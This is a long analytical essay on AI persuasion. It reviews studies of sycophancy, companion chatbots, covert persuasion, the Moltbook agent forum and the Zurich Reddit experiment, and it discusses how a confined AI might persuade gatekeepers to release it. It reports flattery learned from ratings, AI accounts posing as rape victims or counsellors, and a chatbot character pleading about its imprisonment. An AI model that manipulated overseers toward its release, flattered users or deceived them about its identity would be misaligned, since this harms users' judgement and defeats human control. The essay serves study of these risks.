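The best-known test of whether spectacle makes a message more persuasive compared political video with text. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, gave people a political video, a written version of it or neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had really happened if they had watched it, but the video was only slightly better than the text at changing their attitudes or what they said they would do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to expect too much from richer media. They also cite research in which adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to a video conversation didn't make it more persuasive.

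This is strong evidence against the simple idea that moving pictures overwhelm people's judgement. MIT News noted at the time that many people feared deepfakes, fabricated videos that look real, for that reason. The finding about belief in events is less reassuring. If people are more inclined to accept that something happened because they saw it, a fake video may influence them mostly as false evidence, like Cyril's show, and little as rhetoric.

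The experiment also assigned people what to watch or read, whereas outside a study they choose for themselves. Someone who would never open a transcript may watch a clip to the end. Wittenberg later investigated whether the real advantage of video is that it catches and holds attention, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*. A clip in a survey is also hardly a spectacle, since it involves no crowd, no accomplice and no neighbours who have seen the same thing. The result is therefore weak evidence about perceived norms or common knowledge.

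Speaking on video might even make an AI less persuasive, because it would lose much of the speed that explains its lead over expert debaters. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this. None of the AI experiments described so far gave the AI a voice, a face or a camera, and Sasaki and Inaba mention voice and avatars only as something that might change their results. Engineers are building tools for persuasive video. *CogenPVG* (2026), for instance, describes a system in which several AI agents make such videos together. It is not known whether these videos change more minds than the same AI would by writing, but the results for human-made video are a reason to expect a modest difference.

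### Moltbook, a show with AI actors

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post while humans watched. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. The researcher Andrej Karpathy called it one of the most incredible science-fiction-like things he had seen. The price of a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%.

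Much of the Moltbook spectacle was staged. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that journalists found people could post as any agent they liked. Several of the most widely shared screenshots came from people with something to sell, or showed posts that never existed. ArtReview's *AI Is Nothing Without Its Theatre* adds that the screenshot Karpathy was reacting to turned out within hours to be fake.

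Li also tried to estimate how much of the rest came from people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while one whose owner keeps stepping in should not. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores 0.16, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 2, 15 and 1 hours scores 1.38, though the average gap is the same. Li counts agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six episodes that attracted the most attention began with a clearly autonomous agent.

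Irregular posting is an imperfect sign of human involvement, since a computer crash may interrupt an agent's posting and a person can schedule posts at even intervals. Li found some support for the method when a security breach closed the site for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. But the timing scores were unrelated to whether an agent's posts looked like advertising or like a task someone had set it.

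*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a very different estimate, that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. It relies partly on what agents' profiles disclosed, and someone who secretly writes an agent's posts is unlikely to disclose it. The two studies may also define steering differently. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that even an agent nobody interrupts works from files in which its owner has written down its beliefs, personality and rules for posting. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes how people help keep the agents' posts novel when they would otherwise grow alike. When its researchers asked some of the agents standard questions, one replied that it was not "performing for an audience".

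Moltbook affected its human audience much as Cyril's show did. People saw something they couldn't explain by any trick they knew, and concluded that the agents had done it by themselves. Once investigators described the methods, Moltbook seemed much less impressive. Nobody measured beliefs about AI before and after, so it's hard to tell from a few famous reactions and a jump in the price of a coin how many people it convinced.

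In this case, people also used AI agents as actors, which is the reverse of what the third premise describes. It shows that running many accounts can produce a convincing spectacle, but humans seem to have made most of the judgements about what would astonish the public.

### What a confined AI would lack

The four mechanisms differ in how much they need beyond text.

| Mechanism | What the AI needs | What the AI-box setting leaves it |
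|---|---|---|
| Absorption in a story | A reader who wants to be absorbed | Text and two hours of attention, but a reader on guard |
| A staged demonstration | Control over something the audience takes as independent evidence, such as a video, an accomplice or a record of predictions | Only its own claims, which the gatekeeper has reason to doubt |
| Changed ideas of what others accept | A community, and a way to portray it or pose as its members | Unsupported statements about people the gatekeeper can ask for herself |
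| Common knowledge | Several people who can see one another react | Nothing, with a single listener |

The argument's conclusion therefore holds much better for the lower rows than for the top one. A text conversation with one person can test storytelling reasonably well, and using video instead would probably add little. But a hundred separate conversations could all show a large change of attitude without getting any parents into the road, while a public event could fill it with parents who think the same as before. We couldn't predict either result even if we measured very accurately what each person thinks.

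The table is also relevant to splitting the power to release an AI among several people. This makes it harder for the AI to win by persuading one of them, but it gives the AI an audience if it can address them all together. Suppose three of five guards must agree to a release, and each is privately tempted but would be ashamed to be the only one to agree. In separate chats, they may all refuse. In a shared chat, the first guard to waver shows the other four that they are not alone. But a guard who firmly says no in front of the others may have the opposite effect, as Yuu did.

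## Long relationships and changes in values

A play or a protest is over within a day, but parents, teachers and close friends have years to influence someone. In that time they can change what she cares about as well as what she believes. An AI could also spend years talking with Maria, and gradually make her care more about safety without ever asking for her vote on the street closure.

### Why a changed value is hard to check

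If the AI had instead told Maria that a car had hit a child last winter, she could have asked the police. Once she learned that it never happened, she would have concluded, by her own standards, that the AI had wronged her. A changed value is harder to catch because it also changes the standard she judges by. After months of conversations about safety, Maria might say that the AI had shown her how careless she used to be. The Maria of last autumn, who let her children walk to school alone, would have said it had turned her into a worrier, and neither of them would have any facts wrong.

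A false belief can also become hard to check. A man who thinks that spies are following him may take the lack of evidence as proof of their skill. And people can sometimes notice a change in their values, because values seldom all change at once. If Maria still wants her children to be independent, she may notice that she no longer lets them out and wonder why. An old friend could also point out the change, but Maria would still have to decide whether it was for the worse.

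People also change their values for good reasons, such as having a child or living abroad, so a change is not in itself a harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts a value judgement as distorted when it is not true to the person's own values. In the paper's example, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest knows that the forest matters ecologically, but an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The definition works if she has settled values to compare the judgement with, but after years of such conversations even she might not be able to say which values were hers.

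### Three meanings of "hacking" a human

In *Hacking humans*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) distinguishes three things people may mean by an AI "hacking" a human. The AI could get someone to take one specific action, by persuasion, trickery or force. It could change a person's values so that she prefers different outcomes. Or it could overwhelm her independence completely, so that she becomes little more than a weak extension of the AI.

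The AI-box experiment tests only whether the AI can get a person to take one action, releasing it. SoundLogic released the AI and later decided that he shouldn't have, so he could still judge the release by his own standards. Requiring several people to approve a release protects against one person's temporary lapse in judgment. It protects much less if the AI has spent a year changing what all of them care about, and not at all if they have lost their independence, because their approval would then only repeat the AI's decision.

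Sharma and colleagues found some real conversations that look like a loss of independence. Users called Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Some may have been playing a game they enjoyed, and the researchers accept that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether such a user could stop if she wanted to.

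### The ten-minute talk

Most people see nothing wrong with a calm ten-minute conversation between two people who disagree, but think it is wrong to brainwash people into obedience. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks what we should think if such a conversation could brainwash someone. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes, but he thinks an AI might be able to, and points out that people have fallen in love in less time. We may approve of calm conversation partly because we assume it has little effect. An AI that learned our rules from what we say and do would learn that conversation is acceptable, but might not learn that this depends on its having little effect.

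Today's AI is a long way from that. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people for up to ten minutes and asked them to rate their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on, then went part of the way back. GPT-5 also changed people's minds about real decisions they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Changing such a decision could matter a great deal to someone's life, but it is very different from rewriting her goals.

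In a comment on *Hacking humans*, a reader called Dagon objected that power might not be the only thing wrong with brainwashing. Armstrong had described it as keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same thing to them. That would be cruel even if it never changed their mind. Dagon suspected that Armstrong was trying to protect something like free will without defining it, and thought it better to define it and build it into the AI's goals.

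Armstrong replied that power was a factor, but not the only one. His example was the stereotype of conservative parents who panic when their children go to university. He argued that they panic because they expect their children's beliefs and values to change, not because they have any real objection to the teaching methods or content.

Dagon then asked when such a change is bad, and Armstrong answered with a test. Suppose that in some setting, which he calls condition C, an AI can convince any human of any belief. The setting then does nothing to limit the AI, which can instil whatever belief it likes. It is also unlikely to lead people to the truth. If Maria gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and the AI would convince her whether it was true or not, then Bayes' rule gives

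P(true | convinced) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

An onlooker who knew about the AI's power would learn nothing from seeing Maria convinced.

No experiment described so far has come close to meeting condition C. In the quiz, people still chose the right answer 55% of the time when Claude argued for the wrong one. The conspiracy experiments are more worrying because GPT-4o raised people's belief about as much as it lowered it, so its instructions mostly determined which way people moved. Armstrong adds that a setting can be unsafe without meeting his condition. An AI that could convince nine people in ten of most things wouldn't meet it, but few people would want to be alone with that AI.

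The test doesn't answer Dagon's objection, because a cruel method that seldom worked would pass it. But it does explain why a respectable method might stop being acceptable when a much stronger persuader uses it. It also suggests a way to think about values, where there may be no fact to get right. If the same AI could just as easily have spent the winter making Maria care more about drivers' freedom, her new concern for safety reflects the AI's aim more than it reflects her. University differs because students hear lecturers who disagree with one another, and many leave with the values they came with.

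### An AI that is told to satisfy preferences

Even an AI with no aim beyond giving people what they want could end up changing what they want. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong argues that if an AI has to satisfy human preferences and can change them, we should expect it to make them easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it helps her eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

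The researchers express the problem mathematically. In a slightly simplified form, the AI tries to maximise

total score = Σ R(aₜ, θₜ)

where aₜ is what the AI does at step t, θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step, and R is how much she likes the action in that state of mind. The AI can raise the total by choosing actions that suit her, or by changing her state of mind to one that is easier to please.

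Suppose an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first one he sees and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, an AI that plans one step ahead will leave him alone. Over two steps the choices are equal, and over three the AI does better by converting him, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Making the AI plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't help in every case. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so planning less far ahead would lead an AI to use it.

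It is hard to decide whose judgement should count when a person has changed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find problems with all of them. The table shows five, using Bob and a second example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the second example, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he is doing nothing to become one and would hate the life.

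| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, given at least three steps | It ignores how much he would have objected |
| The person's at the end | Converts Bob straight away | Any influence is fine if the victim comes to approve |
| The person's at the start | Leaves Bob alone, but pushes Derek into poetry | Derek is miserable, and nobody can outgrow a bad starting point |
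| The person's as it would have been without the AI | Leaves Bob alone, but still pushes Derek into poetry | Derek is still miserable, and the AI can't help people become better than they would have been |
| Every version of the person must prefer the result to having no AI | Does nothing to Bob | The AI may hardly ever be able to act |

Using the preferences people would have had without the AI is an attractive compromise, because it lets people grow but gives the AI no credit for preferences it created. Armstrong considered the idea too, but thought it wasn't clear how to define such preferences. For a short conversation, researchers can estimate them with a control group, though this gives an average, not what Maria would have preferred. If she has used the same AI since childhood, there may be no sensible answer to what she would have preferred without it. If her friends, doctor and newspaper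 use it as well, removing its influence means imagining a different society.

The preferences someone would have had without talking to an AI are not necessarily good. A lonely man, for example, might have drifted into a violent movement without those conversations. Teachers and therapists exist to change people, and a strict rule against influence would stop an AI from doing either job.

Armstrong looked for a way to detect manipulation without knowing what people would otherwise have wanted. One AI might earn double points for satisfying Maria's wish for safety, and another might earn double for satisfying her wish for convenience. If neither can change what she wants, the difference in points shouldn't affect her values. If they can, the first will make her care more about safety and the second more about convenience. So if people's final values depend heavily on small changes to the AI's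 scoring, that is a sign of manipulation. But Armstrong saw that an AI could also make Maria agree to anything it suggests. Both AIs would earn more points this way, so the test would find no difference between them, even though she had lost all her independence.

### Flattery that nobody planned

Real chatbots can influence people without planning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes intent from incentive, which exists when a behaviour earns an AI more reward in training. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual replies. If people rate flattering replies highly, the chatbot will learn to flatter, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The harmful advisers in the study by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, had hidden aims that the researchers wrote for them.

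People seem to like flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still took their side 51% of the time.

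In one experiment from a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that was readier to disagree. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with the flattering AI rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. There was no comparison group that talked with neither AI, so the gap may come partly from flattery making people stubborn and partly from criticism making them more willing to apologise. The researchers reported that the flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be one reason for the effect.

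People trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, it made no difference whether participants thought the advice came from an AI or a person. Participants judged only one quarrel, soon after getting the advice, so the results don't show that anyone's values had changed. Someone who took every quarrel to the same flattering AI might gradually expect less of herself, but the experiments were too short to test that.

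Flattery can also distort beliefs, even among people who reason well. Suppose Daniel gives his new theory of gravity a 20% chance of being right and asks a chatbot about it. He assumes the chatbot responds like an honest expert, who would praise the theory 80% of the time if it were right and 40% of the time if it were wrong, so each round of praise should double the odds. After five separate rounds, the odds have risen from 1:4 to 8:1, and he is 89% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have praised any theory, so its praise should not have changed his estimate.

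Daniel's mistake is to trust the chatbot, but warning him might not be enough to protect him. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model of a perfectly rational user and a flattering chatbot. The user could still become dangerously confident in a false belief, even when the chatbot never made up a fact and even when the user knew that it might be a flatterer. The simulation shows that such a spiral doesn't require a foolish or ill user, but it can't show how often this happens to real people.

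### Cases of attachment and delusion

In 2023 a software engineer who had studied AI safety for years described falling in love with a chatbot character over several days. The engineer had earlier thought Blake Lemoine was deluded about LaMDA, and set the character up as an ideal girlfriend expecting to find it silly. The character soon asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for someone's entertainment, and the engineer began planning to build her a better memory. The infatuation ended when a restarted chat produced a version of the character who boasted about manipulating people. The engineer thought a real superhuman AI might by then have persuaded its user to release it.

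The engineer became attached to the character despite knowing how language models worked, whereas students who knew how Cyril's tricks worked didn't come to believe in his psychic powers. Knowing that a character is only software may not stop someone from enjoying her company. As far as the account shows, no company or campaigner was trying to win the engineer over, and the model supplied a companion because the engineer had asked for one. This is a single story by someone who found the experience striking enough to publish, so it shows that this can happen to a well-informed person, but not how often it does.

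Much worse cases have reached the courts and the newspapers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who were psychologically harmed by using chatbots, according to them or their families. Some users believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

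An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human readers 78% of the time. According to these labels, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages, and in about 37% it gave the user or the conversation grand significance. When users declared romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to declare love in return within its next three messages, though users expressed fewer delusions at such moments. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

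This fits the idea that flattery and affection keep people talking while their beliefs drift. But people who were already absorbed may have both declared their love and talked for longer, and there was no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and many came from a support group, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often such conversations go badly wrong.

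### How often it happens

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring how often conversations with AI distort people's beliefs or values. They used Claude to screen and classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with it during a week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, most often because the AI validated what the user already believed. Risk was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which carried at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions.

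A risk isn't the same as an effect, so they also looked for signs that harm had actually happened.

| What became distorted | Share of conversations with signs of it | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Value judgements | None detected | – |

Some of these users had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Others had sent personal messages written by the AI and regretted it, saying that the words weren't really theirs.

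These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality. The classification was also fairly rough, since Claude's ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's, but on a scale with only four levels. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could have missed a change that took a year.

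The researchers found no cases involving value judgements, but a study of this kind would probably find few even if there were many. One of the main signs they looked for was regret, such as a user writing that she should have trusted her own instincts. Someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret by her new standards, and might thank the AI.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its next model on such ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse.

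### What a month of conversation changes

Only an experiment can show whether the relationship itself changes people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one that randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

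This finding is a useful check on the worst stories, but three weeks is short for a friendship. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research on longer use in which lonely people turned to AI companions and then grew more distant from the people around them. Without random assignment, it's hard to know whether the companion caused this or whether people used it more because they were already withdrawing.

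The largest experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how much the AI acted like a friend. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity towards or away from a trait. The warm versions joked and talked about having feelings and experiences of their own, while the cold ones were impersonal.

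At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the month, people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference tended to grow. At the end, they were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one caused one extra case for every 23 people. The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing.

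Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on people's immediate reactions is partly to blame, because it rewards warmth when warmth is most appealing. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version of the AI, though, and the warmest version put some people off. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference. The participants had agreed to talk with the AI every weekday, so people who seek out an AI companion on their own might react more strongly or quit sooner.

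The month also changed what people believed about AI in general. Those who had the warm versions ended up 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, although most participants still thought AI systems weren't conscious. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no detectable difference a month later. Nobody had told the AI to argue for this belief, and the change was apparently a side effect of spending time with something that talked as if it had feelings.

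That is a change of belief, and the experiment didn't measure values. But if a gatekeeper came to believe that the AI could suffer, the compassion they already had would be enough to make them want to release it, without any change in their values. The engineer's chatbot character had appealed to the same compassion when she asked about her imprisonment.

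## Why laboratory effects shrink in ordinary life

The people who grew attached to a warm chatbot within a month had agreed to talk with it every weekday. Most experiments on AI persuasion depend on a similar agreement. Researchers recruit the listeners, pay them, choose the topic and ask for an opinion a few minutes later. A campaign to change opinion in a town has none of these advantages. For it to work, people have to start the conversation, stay in it, hear no equally good case from the other side, remember what they heard and act on it.

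### How small losses multiply

Suppose the campaign to close Maria's street offers a chatbot to all 10,000 adults in her town, and everyone who finishes a conversation with it moves 8 points towards supporting the closure. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | What happens | Average shift across the town, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory conditions | All 10,000 people finish a conversation | 8.0 |
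| Starting | Only 1,000 people open the chat | 0.8 |
| Staying | 600 of them finish it | 0.48 |
| Counter-message | Half of the 600 hear an equally good case from the drivers, which cancels the effect | 0.24 |
| Remembering | A third of the effect remains after a month | 0.08 |

The town keeps a hundredth of the laboratory effect, and nobody has yet gone to the council meeting.

A counter-message can be very effective, as the AI corrections of conspiracy theories were. But in ordinary life, a rebuttal from a relative, a newspaper or the other side's chatbot would seldom come as quickly as those corrections did.

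*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each shifted people's views by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and about 0.2 points remained five weeks later. The British experiments, which followed up after five to ten months, found that much less of the effect remained.

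*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuasion had sizable effects on political behaviour in an experiment that used petitions. But signing a petition during a study takes much less effort than attending a council meeting three weeks later.

### Finding people who will talk

Chen and colleagues reduce persuasion to two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, the step at which AI has been improving. In 2025 the team found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models did better than the adverts.

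Getting people to listen looks much harder. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese digest of a news feature in *Science*, Yale researchers ran a Facebook advert offering people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. It reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them stayed for at least two turns. This matches the work of Chen and colleagues, a mostly Yale team who estimated what it costs to find listeners, but the count comes second-hand from the digest.

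If the count is right, 0.9% of the audience had a conversation. An 8-point shift among them moves the average of the whole audience by

0.009 × 8 = 0.07 points

An advert that moved people by only half a point would do more than three times as well if half the audience watched it.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of finding listeners, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They also concluded that the traditional methods were much easier to scale up. A low cost per voter doesn't help once a campaign runs out of people willing to chat. In their first experiment, the chatbot raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. If the 73 people on Facebook had responded similarly, the AI would have won over nine or ten of the 8,000. At that rate, a campaign would have to show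 the advert to more than 8 million people to win over 10,000.

Texting voters directly doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 US midterms. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would mean 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

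PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* suggests in its summary of the Yale research that distrust of AI might reduce the effect further. The experiment gives little support for this, at least among people who have already started talking to a chatbot, because participants whose chatbot identified itself as an AI were persuaded as much as those whose chatbot claimed to be human.

A campaign would not have to search for listeners if people came to the AI on their own, as they do to a good show. About one in eight British voters already used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election, according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* by the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found little evidence that this left people less informed. But if those chatbots had all pushed the same way and moved each of these voters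 by 8 points, the average across all voters would have shifted by one point, about 14 times as much as in the Facebook example.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. These replies were too obviously off topic to persuade many people. A company that wanted to influence its users quietly could tell its chatbot to wait until the subject came up.

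*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a test of this idea. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

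For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

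The researchers wanted to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, so they chose basic income as the topic. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is easy to mention when someone asks about jobs, money or AI. The researchers also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
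| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

For the last row, the researchers treated the answers as yes-or-no votes. The covert effect of 0.034 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift in votes could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

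One reason for the gap is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested economic topics on everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject. The assistant would have had even fewer chances to discuss other political subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

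But rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else, the effect on those who heard the argument was about twice the group average, or 0.068 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. People rated basic income immediately after the open conversation, whereas they might have heard a covert remark weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14. The open conversation was still about two and a half times as effective, perhaps because it contained a median of 212 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 54 in a covert conversation.

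The tenfold gap can be divided into three factors of roughly two to two and a half each: how many people heard the argument, how recently, and how much of it they heard. The division is rough because the people with a recent opening were not a random group. They had chosen to talk about something like work or money just before the survey. The researchers also found that people whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest (1.87 against 0.78), but were no more persuaded, perhaps because the effect of one extra remark is too small to detect.

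The assistant could persuade people when they had a reason to stay on the subject. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with it. People whose version gave a favourable view ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than those whose version was balanced, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Some people seem to have noticed the covert persuasion. Participants given the persuasive assistant agreed more than those given the ordinary one that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were less inclined to keep using it, by 0.14 points. The researchers argue that a company wanting a bigger effect would have to persuade more openly, which would drive more users away. That is plausible, but during the experiment both groups trusted their assistant about equally and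 sent it about as many messages. Participants were also paid to use it, so the study can't show how many unpaid users would have left.

The study also doesn't show how much a more determined company could achieve. The instructions were mild, the models had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. On the other hand, people would probably have been harder to persuade on an issue where they already had firm views. A month of familiarity is also a poor guide to the effects of relying on the same assistant for years.

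Covert influence may be easier where people ask for a recommendation, because they raise the subject themselves. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose that one. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the recommendation changed the choice of about 18 people in 100. A shop might care more about which book people choose than about their politics, but swaying a choice between two unfamiliar books takes much less persuasion than changing a political opinion.

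### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not volunteered for a study. For about four months they secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They counted a success whenever the poster publicly said that one of these accounts had changed their mind.

The neuroscientist David Eagleman reports that AI accounts using information such as the poster's age, location and politics succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saw only the post and 9% for those trained on earlier winning comments. Human users average about 3%. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…* (Linch, 2026) puts the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

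These people were in their normal lives, which makes the test more realistic than a paid survey. But the forum removes the first obstacle in the chain, since everyone who posts there has picked a topic and asked for counterarguments. Saying "you changed my mind" is also a normal courtesy there, and doesn't show how far an opinion moved or for how long. The human average presumably includes many hasty replies. A fairer comparison would randomly assign the same posts to an AI and to people trying equally hard.

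The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Eagleman writes that they "simply made better arguments", but claiming such experience gives readers a reason to believe someone regardless of the argument. Linch thinks the lies make the test more realistic, because a malicious AI would lie too. That seems right for judging the danger from such an AI. But the lies make the test less useful for judging how well AI argues, because nobody knows how many people would have changed their minds without them.

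### Fake crowds and a real gatekeeper

Governments and companies have tried AI persuasion in public too, apparently with less success. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used its models. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

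These failures are real, but the first report is old by AI standards, and such reports cover only operations that were caught, so they may miss the most effective ones.

More recently, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but a fake crowd can also influence people by making an opinion look common. Checking whether a single post won an argument would not reveal that effect.

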